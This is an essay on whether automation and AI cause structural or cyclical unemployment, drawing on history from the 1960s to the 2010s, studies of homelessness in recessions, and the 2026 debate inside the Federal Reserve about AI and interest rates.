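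The 1970s were worse. Unemployment reached about 6% in 1971, and the Fed kept interest rates low. Inflation was about 11% in 1974, fell during a deep recession, and then rose to 13.5% in 1980. The Fed then raised interest rates high enough to bring inflation down, and unemployment peaked at 10.8% in late 1982. There are other explanations besides Orphanides's. Oil prices jumped twice, and Clarida, Galí and Gertler argued in 2000 that the Fed had responded too weakly to inflation. But most explanations allow some role for the misjudged natural rate.

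When high unemployment returned, Killingsworth felt vindicated. The average number of unemployed people rose from 2.8 million in 1969 to 5.7 million in the 1970s, and by 1978 the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers was talking about structural problems. Killingsworth was right that stimulus could no longer bring unemployment down to 4% at a tolerable rate of inflation. But faster automation is a poor explanation, because productivity growth was slowing that decade. Ruling out automation as the cause of unemployment therefore doesn't establish that the cause is weak demand. A central bank could also repeat the mistake of the 1970s if it counted on an AI productivity boom that came late.

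### The slow recovery after 2008

Unemployment reached 10.0% in October 2009 and was still 9.5% the following summer. In August 2010 Narayana Kocherlakota, the president of the Minneapolis Fed, gave a speech that blamed a mismatch between workers and jobs. Employers were advertising more jobs, yet unemployment had hardly fallen. He calculated that unemployment would have been about 6.5% if its relationship to job openings had stayed as it was before mid-2008. The three-point difference was two-thirds of the rise in unemployment since the end of 2007. He said the Fed had no means of turning construction workers into manufacturing workers. In 2011 he voted twice against further stimulus.

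Others blamed machines for unemployment. In a 2011 interview, President Obama pointed to cash machines that replaced bank tellers and airport kiosks that replaced check-in staff, as Yglesias (2025) recalls in *It's time to take AI job loss seriously*. Yglesias, a journalist, argued at the time that the problem was too little stimulus. Like Bivens a decade later, he took slow productivity growth as evidence that automation was not to blame.

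The economists Edward Lazear and James Spletzer tested the structural explanation in *The United States Labor Market: Status Quo or a New Normal?* (2012). Lazear had chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under George W. Bush, so he had little partisan reason to favor Obama's stimulus. They found that none of the structural causes they examined could account for the rise in unemployment, whether shifts between industries, changes in the makeup of the labor force, or mismatch between job seekers and openings. Mismatch had increased in the recession but then fell at the same rate, as a cyclical problem would. Other economists measured mismatch directly and attributed at most about a third of the rise in unemployment to it.

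Kocherlakota changed his mind, and in September 2012 he proposed that the Fed keep interest rates near zero until unemployment fell below 5.5%, as long as the inflation outlook stayed under 2.25%. By 2014 he was voting against his colleagues because he thought they were doing too little. The Fed left rates near zero until December 2015. Unemployment fell to 3.5% in September 2019, and inflation remained low.

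This result is strong evidence against the mismatch diagnosis, but the fall in unemployment alone would not be. Ten years is long enough for a construction worker to retrain, move or retire, so structural unemployment might also have faded by 2019. The cyclical explanation is more convincing because mismatch had already declined by 2012, and because the people who had seemed hardest to employ found jobs once employers needed them.

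Bivens and Zipperer give the example of software, used by many employers in the mid-2010s, that rejected anyone who had been out of work for six months. Some people proposed banning the practice. A ban might have helped one unemployed person get a job ahead of another, but there would still have been too few jobs. As overall unemployment fell, long-term unemployment fell even faster.

The delay hurt employment. According to Yglesias, 80.2% of people aged 25 to 54 had jobs in the spring of 2007, just under 75% in the winter of 2009–10, and only 77.1% four years later. The gap between the first and last figures is about 4 million people. After the pandemic, when governments spent far more freely, this employment rate recovered from a deeper fall in about three years. Inflation also reached 9% in 2022, although disrupted supply was partly responsible.

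Even the long recovery left some people behind. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs was 80.6% in January 2020, below the nearly 82% of spring 2000. The shortfall was mostly among men. In Bureau of Labor Statistics data, about 89% of men in that age group had jobs in 2000, 87.5% in 2007 and 86.4% in 2019. Many of the men without jobs weren't looking for work, so they did not count as unemployed. Manufacturing had regained only about half of the jobs it lost in the recession. Black unemployment, at about 6%, was still nearly twice the white rate, much as in 1964. A few more years of low unemployment might have drawn more of these people back to work, but the pandemic ended the recovery.

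### If machines can also do the next job

In both the 1960s and the 2010s, displaced people could move into work that machines couldn't do. The commission projected that the number of clerical workers would grow from 10.7 million to 14.6 million by 1975. Billing jobs like Neil's helped replace the jobs that automation eliminated on farms and in factories. If software takes over clerical work and also the jobs that clerks would otherwise move into, the past success of stimulus is much weaker evidence that it will work again.

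The commission's optimism also depended on inventions spreading slowly. Its researchers found that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach the market and another five to have a large effect on the economy. Anything that would matter much by 1976 should therefore have been visible in 1966, and the commission did not try to look further ahead. Yglesias, who was right about the cash machines, wrote in 2025 that it was time to think seriously about AI displacing workers.

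In the commission's line of job seekers, higher demand helped the people at the back in the 1960s because employers ran out of people at the front. If a machine could do most tasks for less than a person's wage, employers would choose it over nearly everyone in the line, as they chose trucks over horses. Higher demand would then lead them to hire people only when chips or electricity ran short, or when customers wanted a human to do the work. These three episodes don't show how likely that is.

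## Homelessness in recessions and what reduces it

Most people who lost their jobs after 2008 eventually found new ones. Some had also lost their homes, and a new job doesn't bring back an apartment that has been rented to someone else. If weak spending causes homelessness in a recession, macroeconomic policy that restores spending should end it. That would require recessions to increase homelessness by taking away people's wages, and recoveries to reduce it by restoring them.

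National counts of homeless people don't closely follow unemployment. Unemployment doubled between December 2007 and October 2009, but the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) counted about 640,000 homeless people in January 2008 and 637,000 in January 2010. In January 2024, with unemployment below 4%, the count reached a record of more than 770,000, according to HUD (2024). The count covers people who are in shelters, in cars or on the street on one night in January. It leaves out anyone sleeping on a relative's sofa, so it could miss much of the harm that a recession does.

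### From a lost job to a lost home

Suppose Ruth, the billing clerk whose employer ran short of customers, pays $1,300 a month in rent and can't get her other costs below $800. Unemployment insurance pays her $1,500. That leaves her $600 short each month, so her savings of $2,400 last four months. In a weak job market where 22% of the unemployed find work each month, she has a 37% chance of still being out of work when her savings run out (0.78⁴). If 27% find work each month, the chance is 28%. If her rent were $200 lower, her savings would last six months, and the chance would be 23% even in the weak market. Without the benefits, her savings would last just over a month.

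People who run out of savings often borrow on credit cards and fall behind on rent, according to Brookings (2021). When they face eviction, many move in with family or friends. Those who have nobody to take them in, or who can no longer stay with their hosts, may end up in a shelter or a car. Most people avoid homelessness. By January 2021, nearly one in four of the country's 43 million renter households had missed at least one payment during the pandemic, but only a small fraction of them became homeless.

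Anthony Orlando, a real estate professor, said in Marketplace's *Pandemic could cause twice as much homelessness as the Great Recession* (2021) that homelessness is one of the last effects of a recession to appear, because people first use whatever savings, family help or stimulus payments they can get. Homelessness might therefore peak after the recession has ended, when governments are already withdrawing support.

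People also lost their homes to foreclosure in the recession that began in 2007. Metropolitan areas with more foreclosures in one year tended to have more homelessness the next, even after allowing for local economic conditions and lasting differences between areas. The link was strongest for single people and for those sleeping outside. Lower interest rates can prevent some foreclosures by reducing mortgage payments, but they do much less for a tenant who owes back rent.

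### Job markets, budget cuts and evictions

In England, the budget cuts came after the recession, which makes it possible to separate their effects. *The impact of economic downturns and budget cuts on homelessness claim rates* (Loopstra, Reeves and colleagues, 2016) followed 323 local authorities from 2004 to 2012. A 10% fall in local output per person was associated with 0.45 more applications for homelessness help per 1,000 households, and a 10% cut in local authority spending with 0.83 more. Changes in unemployment made no detectable difference. After further adjustment for housing costs, migration and similar factors, the link with output weakened but the link with spending held.

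The average application rate fell from 10.4 per 1,000 households in 2004 to 3.5 in 2009, despite the recession. It then rose to 4.1 by 2011, while local authorities were cutting spending by about 5% a year. The expected rise from two such cuts was about 0.9, somewhat more than the actual rise of 0.6. Some of the strongest links were with cuts to social care and to income support for poor pensioners, most of whom were not working. The study therefore gives some support to the fiscal side of macroeconomic repair, since a government that keeps up spending in a slump avoids these cuts, but little support to the idea that new jobs are what keep people housed.

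*Factors Associated With Rising Homelessness Within US States, 2019 to 2024* (Leifheit, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) examined yearly changes in homelessness in all 50 states and Washington, DC. Unemployment, average rents and emergency rental assistance showed no clear association with the next count, but homelessness grew by 0.36 percentage points less for each extra 1% of a state's population and time that an eviction moratorium covered. The researchers estimated that in the average state the 2022 count was 11% above the previous one, and would have been about 20% above it without moratoria. States that kept moratoria for longer may have differed in other ways, but the result makes sense because a moratorium stops arrears from leading to eviction.

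The unemployment result is less informative than it looks. The researchers compared each homeless count with conditions in the year before. They left out the January 2021 count because the pandemic had disrupted it, so their analysis excludes 2020, when unemployment soared. Their method also removes changes shared by all states in a given year, which include most of the effects of a national recession. In 2019, states with unemployment one percentage point higher had nearly 5 more homeless people per 10,000 residents.

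It is also uncertain whether rental assistance worked. Giving every low-income renter household one month's rent was estimated to slow the growth of homelessness by about 8 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a 21-point reduction to a 5-point increase.

The best evidence that jobs affect homelessness comes from Canada. Lkhagvasuren and Tuvaandorj (2025), in *Labor Market Impact on Homelessness*, tracked 31,588 adults who first used a shelter in 2014. Their spells of shelter use lasted almost a year on average. Spells were about a month (9%) shorter where the local employment rate grew 1% a year faster than the national rate.

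The formula for the unemployment rate also works for homelessness, with people losing and finding housing instead of jobs. Spells that are 9% shorter would therefore reduce homelessness by about 9%, as long as people don't become homeless at a higher rate. The study can't show whether this holds, because it follows only people already in shelters. It also compares just ten regions, so something other than jobs could explain the difference.

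### When a boom raises rents

A boom might well make more people homeless. When incomes rise in a city with few empty apartments, people with good jobs bid up the rent, and people whose pay has not kept up may have to leave.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, studied 384 local areas from 2012 to 2018. *Better HUD Oversight of Data Collection Could Improve Estimates of Homeless Population* (2020) found that a $100 rise in median monthly rent was associated with about 9% more homelessness, with a margin of error from 2% to 16%. Unemployment again had no statistically significant link to homelessness. But these were years of recovery, and the margin of error ranged from about 5% less homelessness to about 5% more for each extra percentage point of unemployment.

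Taken at face value, the Canadian and American estimates imply that a boom could help people leave shelters sooner without reducing homelessness overall. If the employment rate rose by an extra 1% and rents by $100, shorter spells would reduce homelessness by about 9% and higher rents would increase it by about 9%. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies cover different countries and neither proves cause and effect.

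Between 2012 and 2019, national unemployment fell by half. According to GAO, homelessness fell by 26% in both suburban and rural areas over the same period but rose by 13% in major cities. *A structural analysis of U.S. homelessness through Markov random fields* (Smith and Bhaduri, 2026) found that rent, income and the cost of one-bedroom homes were the best predictors of homelessness across states from 2007 to 2024. The paper quotes the journalist Brian Goldstone, who followed working families without homes in Atlanta and called the problem "an emergency born less of poverty than prosperity". It also cites a book by Colburn and Aldern, which points out that Seattle has four times as much homelessness per person as Cincinnati, and that poor cities such as Detroit have little.

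Higher rents don't always increase homelessness. Zillow, the property website, found that homelessness dropped in Houston and Tampa from 2011 to 2016 even though rents rose. Houston had a large program for moving people from the street into subsidized apartments.

Homelessness that grows when rents rise in a boom may not shrink when rents fall in a slump. *Sticky Homelessness* (Yun, 2025) examined American metropolitan areas between 2011 and 2020. A 1% rise in median rent went with about 2% more chronic homelessness, meaning long-term or repeated homelessness among people with disabilities, but falls in rent made almost no difference. Yun suggests that, much like hysteresis in unemployment, being homeless damages people's ability to earn, so they can no longer afford rents they could once have paid. The evidence on falling rents is thin, because rents fell in only 49 of 765 cases. But if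 Yun is right, keeping people housed during a recession is much better than relying on the recovery to rehouse them.

### Hard-hit cities where homelessness fell

Brookings examined four metropolitan areas that the foreclosure crisis hit especially hard. In Las Vegas, homelessness rose from 2008 to 2010 and then fell every year until 2020. In Phoenix and in Riverside, California, it mostly fell over the same period. In Los Angeles, it fell until about 2012 and then rose as the local economy strengthened.

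The job market's recovery is consistent with the fall in homelessness in Las Vegas, but it can't explain why homelessness was already falling in Phoenix and Riverside during the recession, or why it rose in Los Angeles afterwards. Housing costs probably account for some of the difference. Builders had put up far more houses around Las Vegas, Phoenix and Riverside than buyers wanted after the crash, while Los Angeles remained short of homes.

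Federal aid also grew when Congress put $1.5 billion into the Homelessness Prevention and Rapid Re-Housing Program in the 2009 stimulus act. Over three years, the program paid rent, arrears, deposits and moving costs for people about to lose their homes and people already in shelters. This may help explain why the national homeless count stayed flat while unemployment doubled, and the timing fits the turn in Las Vegas. But communities across the country received the money at about the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group. Some recipients would also have kept their homes without the aid.

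Funding also increased for permanent supportive housing, which combines a long-term rent subsidy with services such as health care. Soucy and Moses credit it with helping to cut chronic homelessness by 35% between 2008 and 2016 in *Top 5 Immediate Takeaways from HUD's Primary Annual Report on Homelessness*. They write for the National Alliance to End Homelessness, which campaigns for such funding. GAO found no link between permanent housing programs and total homelessness, although it cites an earlier study that found a modest reduction. GAO's data begin in 2012, too late to test the 2009 program.

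Some of the recorded fall in homelessness may be due to counting errors. GAO excluded counts from before 2012 because they were less reliable. In those years, 6% of local counts changed by more than half from one year to the next, compared with 3.9% in later years.

### A forecast of pandemic homelessness

In January 2021 the Economic Roundtable, a Los Angeles research group, predicted that the pandemic recession would cause twice as much homelessness as the 2008 recession. Its report, *Locked Out* (Flaming, Orlando et al., 2021), estimated that about 10% of the unemployment caused by the 2008 recession in Los Angeles led to some kind of homelessness. The report applied similar links between unemployment and homelessness to the pandemic's job losses and forecast 603,000 more homeless working-age adults nationally by 2023. It expected about 85% of them to stay on other people's sofas and the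 rest, about 90,000, to be in shelters or on the street.

HUD's count rose from about 580,000 in January 2020 to about 653,000 in January 2023. The timing of this increase doesn't fit a recession, though its size, about 73,000, is close to the forecast. The count had hardly changed by January 2022, and most of the increase came during 2022, when jobs were plentiful. The count rose another 18% in the year to January 2024, after the forecast peak, then fell by about 3% in the following year, to 745,652. It leaves out people sleeping on other people's sofas, so it can't be used to test the prediction about them.

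The forecast also described what would happen without large government programs to create jobs. In The Seattle Times' *How much will homelessness rise?*, the homelessness researcher Dennis Culhane called it a "warning alarm for the potential impact of doing nothing". Congress provided substantial aid, including direct payments, larger unemployment benefits and rental assistance, and governments at several levels restricted evictions.

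Soucy and Moses blame much of the later rise on the end of emergency funding. Rents also rose sharply after 2020, and HUD attributed part of the 2024 increase in New York and Illinois to immigration. The national figures can't separate these causes, but homelessness stayed roughly level while the aid was in place and reached a record after employment had recovered. This suggests that restoring jobs is not enough to keep homelessness down.

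### Losing work to automation in an expensive city

A slump tends to hold down Ruth's rent, and her landlord may accept late payment because a new tenant would be hard to find. Suppose Neil, the clerk whose employer replaced him with billing software, lives in a city where companies that make such software are hiring. His landlord could replace him within a week and probably charge the new tenant more. In a city of a million people, 1,600 of them homeless, GAO's estimate implies that a $100 rise in rent would go with about 140 more homeless people, and the city's unemployment rate might not rise.

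A cut in interest rates could help Neil if it led another local firm to hire him. It could also raise his rent, although cheaper loans would help builders add apartments over several years. Help with rent arrears or a delay in eviction would keep him housed for a while, whatever caused his unemployment. If automation put so many people out of work that the city's total income fell, rents would probably fall too, and Neil's position would be more like Ruth's.

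None of these studies measures homelessness caused by automation. Their unemployment figures don't distinguish Ruth from Neil, and the Canadian study has no information on why people were out of work. To measure automation's effect on homelessness directly, researchers would need to follow people whose employers had automated their jobs and link them to eviction or shelter records.

A program limited to people whom software had replaced could miss much of the harm. Flaming and colleagues found that the workers most at risk of long-term unemployment and homelessness earned less than the poverty line, mostly in part-time jobs. A billing clerk like Neil usually has more to fall back on. But if he takes a job in a shop, the person the shop would otherwise have hired may be unable to pay her rent, and the program would not help her.

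## The argument that automation causes structural unemployment

Help with the rent would give Neil, the clerk who lost his job to billing software, more time to look for work, but stimulus might not help him find it. Two Federal Reserve governors, Lisa Cook and Michael Barr, said in speeches a week apart in February 2026 that AI might leave people unemployed while the economy was growing well, and that interest rates might then be the wrong tool.

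### Cook's argument

Cook's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI raises productivity, so output can keep growing strongly.
2. Employers may shed workers before new kinds of jobs appear, so unemployment may rise and some people may leave the labor force.
3. In a productivity boom, that rise in unemployment may not mean that the economy has more slack.
4. Lower interest rates may therefore be unable to reduce it without adding to inflation.
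5. Education and workforce policies may suit the problem better, because governments can aim them at the people affected.

Cook was cautious about this. She saw early signs of displacement in weaker demand for coders and higher unemployment among recent graduates, but overall unemployment was 4.3% and layoffs were low. She also expected new work to appear eventually, and cited an estimate that 60% of today's occupations did not exist in 1940.

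Cook's claim about slack is the weak point, because it doesn't follow from strong growth and displacement. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods. AI raises what it could produce to $106, but people spend only enough to buy $103 at the same prices. Output has grown by a strong 3%, yet there is still $3 of slack, and more spending would put people to work making the rest. Cook is right only if something prevents the unemployed from making those extra goods, in which case the economy could never really have produced $106.

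Cook had another reason to doubt that rates should fall. The neutral rate is the interest rate at which the economy has full employment and steady inflation. Companies' heavy investment in data centers and chips, made in the hope of later productivity gains, may have pushed the neutral rate above its pre-pandemic level. A central bank that cut rates to what used to be normal could then overheat the economy. Cook thought the neutral rate might fall again once the productivity gains arrived, or if more income went to people already well off. By October she was calling inflationary pressure from AI a top risk for 2027, according to Saphir (2026), in *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*.

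### Barr's three scenarios

In one of three possible futures Barr described, AI spreads gradually, perhaps a bit faster than earlier technologies such as electricity. Productivity grows at least as fast as in the late 1990s, and unemployment rises somewhat for a while because people have the wrong skills, but many retrain.

He called another scenario a "jobless boom". In it, AI agents and robots take over much of the professional, factory and driving work, and the remaining jobs are in a few manual or highly skilled trades, or in roles where customers want a human. Layoffs rise sharply, and a large share of the population becomes essentially unemployable even though the economy is far richer.

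In the remaining scenario, AI stalls, perhaps for lack of training data, electricity or capital. Investors find they have overbuilt, as they did with railroads in the late 19th century, and the main danger is now to the financial system rather than the job market. As with the bust that Bivens feared, ordinary stimulus would be the right response for the people who lost work.

Barr thought the evidence at the time best fit gradual adoption, though AI has become much more capable since he spoke. He expected the disruption to be painful but fairly short.

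His warning that structural and cyclical causes are hard to tell apart in real time applies even if one of these scenarios comes true exactly. In the early months, gradual adoption and a jobless boom could both produce strong growth and a modest rise in unemployment. A stall could begin while automation was still displacing office workers, so that some of the unemployed would need demand to recover and others would need a new occupation.

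Barr also thought the AI boom was unlikely to justify lower interest rates. Faster productivity growth lets wages rise without pushing up prices, but it also raises the neutral rate, because companies want to borrow more and households save less when they expect to earn more later.

Neither governor explained in detail why displaced people would stay unemployed. There are at least three possible reasons, and they call for different policies.

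### When the unemployed can't do the available jobs

The most familiar reason is a mismatch between workers and job openings. Neil can prepare invoices, but the openings are for nurses and electricians, or in a city where he can't afford to live.

A small group of mismatched workers can noticeably raise the national unemployment rate. Suppose displaced clerks and similar workers make up a tenth of the labor force, and only 9% of the unemployed among them find a job each month, instead of the usual 27%. If they lose work at the usual rate of 1.3% a month, their unemployment rate is 12.6% (0.013/0.103). Everyone else's rate stays at 4.6%, so the national rate rises from 4.6% to 5.4%.

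If stimulus did nothing for the clerks, a central bank could return the national rate to 4.6% only by pushing unemployment among everyone else down to 3.7%. Employers would probably bid up the pay of nurses and electricians well before that. Cook's claim about slack is most convincing in this situation. If training doubled the clerks' job-finding rate to 18%, the national rate would fall to 4.8% without any stimulus. Help with moving costs or easier licensing could have a similar effect.

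### When old tasks disappear faster than new ones appear

Training is less useful if employers want fewer workers overall. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo analyze this in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) by treating production as a set of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. In their model, technology changes the demand for labor in three ways.

Neil's employer could experience all three effects. The software takes over invoicing (the displacement effect). It also lowers the cost of selling furniture, and if the firm sells more as a result, it needs more people to sand tables and drive vans (the productivity effect). The firm may also need someone to do work that didn't exist before, such as settling disputes the software flags (the reinstatement effect).

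The productivity effect depends on how much the technology saves. If Neil cost his employer $4,000 a month and the software that replaces him costs $400, there is $3,600 a month to spend on something else. If the software costs $3,900, Neil still loses his job, but the saving is only $100. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies like this "so-so", and argue that they can be worse for workers than brilliant ones.

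By their estimates, displacement reduced American demand for labor by about 0.5% a year from 1947 to 1987, and new tasks added back about as much. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.7% a year while new tasks added only 0.35%. Over those thirty years, the shortfall in labor demand adds up to about 10%.

However, Acemoglu and Restrepo did not observe these tasks directly. They inferred them from changes in labor's share of income within industries, so an increase in employers' power to hold down pay could be mistaken for automation. Unemployment was only about 4.4% in 2017, so a shortage of new tasks seems to have held down wages, and perhaps the number of people looking for work, more than it raised unemployment.

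If there aren't enough tasks for people at current wages, teaching Neil to be an electrician mostly changes who gets the available work. A government would do more by making it cheaper to hire people relative to buying machines, or by paying for jobs itself. If the new tasks are only delayed, it could support people's incomes until the tasks arrive.

### When work doesn't pay enough to live on

In the bleakest case, cheap machines could replace workers as cheap trucks replaced horses. If a machine does an hour of clerical work for $6, employers have little reason to pay a clerk more. Over 2,000 hours a year, that comes to $12,000, less than the $15,600 Ruth pays in rent. Retraining helps only if Neil can learn something that machines can't do almost as cheaply, and new tasks help only if employers give them to people.

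Abolishing the minimum wage might reduce unemployment in these circumstances, but Neil would work full-time and still be unable to pay his rent. He needs an income that doesn't depend on the market value of his labor, such as a government payment or income from part ownership of the machines. Barr said that in a jobless boom, society would have to rethink the safety net so that the gains didn't go only to a small group of owners and "AI superstars". In February he found little evidence that AI had yet affected wage growth or the distribution of income.

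### A simulated market with AI applicants

The same technology can displace more or fewer people, depending on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%.

Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labor market of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside humans. In this search-and-matching model, people take time to find openings and firms take time to fill them. The AI systems cost 70% as much as a person and apply to five firms in every period. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, add positions they expect to be profitable, and replace an employee with AI if the saving over 12 periods exceeds the cost of firing. Fofanah ran each version of the model 30 times with AI and 30 times without.

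| Price elasticity of demand | Rise in unemployment (percentage points) | Fewer people employed, out of 300 | People dismissed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 | 21.6 | 22 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 22 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 14 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 9 |

This follows from the model's revenue formula. Each firm starts with eight positions, and the eighth brings in 1.2 times a person's wage. Further positions bring in less, because the firm has to lower its price to sell more. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, a twelfth position brings in only 0.92 times the wage, so a firm would lose money by hiring a person for it. With an elasticity of 8, it brings in 1.14 times the wage, so hiring a person is still profitable. AI ended up with about a third of the jobs in every case, but there were many more jobs in total when demand was more elastic.

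When Fofanah fixed the number of positions, AI raised unemployment by 23.7 percentage points instead of 4.1. Someone who believed in a fixed lump of labor would predict roughly the larger increase. Most of the people firms dismissed also found work again. At an elasticity of 2, the unemployment gap between runs with and without AI peaked at 9.1 points just after AI arrived, narrowed to 2.9 by the middle of the run, then widened to 4.5. The early peak resembles the delay that Cook feared.

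Cheaper AI also displaced fewer people. When AI cost as much as a human, unemployment rose by 9.2 percentage points, entirely through reduced hiring. Firms still filled many openings with AI because it applied constantly and never turned down a job for better pay, but it saved them no money, so they had less reason to expand. This agrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo's warning about so-so technologies, which replace workers but raise productivity little.

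The simulation can't be used to predict how much unemployment to expect in the United States. About 32% of its people are out of work after AI arrives, and wages never change. It also leaves out the worst case for demand. Customers who keep eating ten hot dogs no matter how cheap they get have an elasticity of zero, and the lowest Fofanah tried was 1.5. A single furniture maker can take customers from its rivals by cutting prices, but furniture makers can't all do this if they all buy the same software.

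### Telephone operators and factory robots

Around 1920, operating a telephone switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. AT&T then began replacing operators with mechanical switches, one city at a time, which let economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compare cities that had switched with cities that had not. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), they found that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80% once a city switched. But young women who entered the job market afterwards were about as likely to have a job as those who had entered before, because office and service work grew.

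The women who were already operators did worse. Ten years later they were more likely to have stopped working, and those still employed were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Younger women were finding work, so there was no general shortage of it, and targeted help would have suited the former operators better than stimulus. This was also a fairly mild case of automation, since operating jobs were only about 2% of young women's employment in a typical city and AT&T took decades to finish automating them.

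Industrial robots did broader damage to the places that used them. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of Americans with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Other local industries did not hire enough people to make up for the losses. By the paper's estimate, each robot eliminated about 3.3 jobs, for a total of roughly 400,000.

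Job losses to robots were serious for the factory towns of the Midwest, but they amounted to less than 0.3% of national employment, and national unemployment was only 4.6% in 2007. A general stimulus would have raised spending mostly in places where robots weren't the problem.

Robots don't always reduce employment. Germany had far more of them relative to its workforce, yet Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that new service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs. Many German manufacturers moved their existing workers to new tasks, and fewer young people started in factories. The effect of robots on employment therefore depends partly on what employers do with the workers they replace.

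### Whether the Fed should cut rates anyway

Congress told the Fed to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and did not mention growth. Axios' *How the Fed would respond to AI-pocalypse* quotes Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor as chairman, and Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, making this point. Daly thought the mandate would keep the Fed focused on the labor market if output soared while nobody could find work.

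The Fed has been in a similar position before. After the mild recession of 2001, companies used the computers and software they had bought in the 1990s to produce more while adding few jobs. Output grew by 4.3% in 2003, but unemployment reached 6.3% that June. The Fed cut its interest rate target to 1% and left it there for a year. Unemployment then fell to 4.4% by late 2006, while prices other than food and energy rose by little more than 2% a year.

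This is the best historical objection to Cook's argument, because a productivity boom had come with rising unemployment, much of which turned out to be slack. But Ned Gramlich, the Fed governor who defended lower rates in 2003, assumed that inflation was falling. In late 2026 inflation was rising, and it had been above the Fed's goal for more than five and a half years. Low rates also carry other risks, and the economist John Taylor later blamed the low rates of those years for feeding the housing bubble.

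The mandate by itself does not require a rate cut either. The Fed understands maximum employment as the highest level the economy can sustain without inflation rising sharply. If automation has raised the natural rate of unemployment, that maximum is lower, so Cook could accept everything Powell and Daly said about the mandate and still oppose a cut.

Another objection is that people whom experts had called unemployable found jobs in the booms of the 1960s and late 2010s. When applicants are scarce, employers drop requirements and train people themselves. The displaced clerks' job-finding rate in the calculation above might then rise from 9% to 15% without any government program. Some mismatch therefore exists only because employers have enough applicants to avoid training people, and a strong economy can cure it. But employers who can buy an hour of clerical work from a machine for $6 don't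 need to train people for that work, even when applicants are scarce.

### The Fed's task force

Warsh has asked outsiders to help settle some of these questions. In July 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) named three people to lead a task force on productivity and jobs, one of five task forces that will report to its rate-setting committee. The leaders are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic; and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive. In their *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026), US senators asked Warsh to make sure the group included someone who represents workers.

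The task force held a conference in San Francisco on November 16. Warsh presented three scenarios that Fed staff had begun to model, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Outlines Three Super Intelligence Scenarios for U.S. Jobs and Growth* (2026). In the first, workers and owners share the gains and the country stays near full employment. In the second, growth is strong, but displaced workers have trouble finding new jobs and unemployment rises above the level consistent with full employment. In the third, AI investment disappoints, stocks fall and unemployment rises. Warsh called these illustrations, not forecasts.

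These scenarios are close to Barr's, except that the one with displacement is much milder than a jobless boom. Unemployment in that scenario comes from frictions in the labor market, so training and job placement are more natural responses than new sources of income.

Andreessen expects AI to have less effect than its enthusiasts or critics think. He argued that regulation and weak competition keep health care, education and housing from changing quickly, which would limit both job losses and growth (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). If he is right, those industries could also hire some displaced workers, though many of their jobs require licenses or degrees that a billing clerk doesn't have. But the head of Providence, a large hospital system, told the same conference that AI was saving some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day,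 so regulation isn't protecting all clerical work in health care.

The Fed's leaders also disagree about interest rates. Warsh has previously suggested that AI could let the economy grow faster without inflation, which might permit lower rates. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said in November that lasting productivity gains could instead raise rates by making companies want to invest more. Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that many of Warsh's colleagues were ready to support further rate increases, and that several blamed data centers for raising the prices of chips, electricity and copper.

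As of November 21, the task force had not settled which workers AI would affect most or how the Fed should set interest rates in response, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026). Warsh wants recommendations from all five groups by the end of the year, but has warned that some may be late.

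## How automation and recessions can cause each other

Displacement and weak spending can cause each other, although the scenarios that the Fed's staff began to model put them in separate futures. Neil lost his job to billing software and can no longer afford a new table. If enough people are in his position, Ruth's employer runs short of customers and lays her off. The firm may then use the quiet months to install the same software. If it does, more spending won't bring Ruth's job back, because the firm will no longer need her to prepare invoices when customers return.

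### How automation could cause a slump

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy made up of workers, who spend everything they earn, and capitalists, who own the machines and are roughly the richest tenth of households. Capitalists value wealth for its own sake and save a larger share of their income as they get richer.

Let *Y* be total output and *J* the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Workers receive (1 − *J*) × *Y* and spend all of it. Capitalists have to buy the rest of the output, either to consume or to invest, so

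*J* × *Y* = capitalists' consumption + investment.

Suppose the right-hand side is $40. If *J* is 0.40, output is $100 and workers earn $60. Now AI takes over more tasks and raises *J* to 0.44. If output stayed at $100, workers would earn and spend only $56. Capitalists would earn $44 but still spend $40, leaving $4 of goods unsold. Firms cut production to $96, wages fall to about $54, and sales fall to about $94. Firms keep cutting until output reaches about $91 (40/0.44). Workers now earn about $51, a smaller share of a smaller total, while capitalists still earn $40.

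In the full model, capitalists' spending can change. Automation encourages firms to buy more machines, but falling sales discourage them from doing so. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) unchanged, the two effects cancel and output falls just as in the example. If the central bank cuts the rate, capitalists consume more and firms invest more. Their spending would have to rise from $40 to $44 just to keep output at $100, and further to make use of what the new machines can produce.

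Fornaro and Wolf also simulate a gradual rise in *J* from 0.40 to 0.43. If the central bank maintains full employment, output eventually rises by 10%. Workers gain too, because their share of output falls only from 60% to 57%. If the central bank leaves the real interest rate unchanged, output ends up 7% lower. The 10% gain is an assumption that Fornaro and Wolf call highly speculative, and they don't claim that a slump is the most likely outcome.

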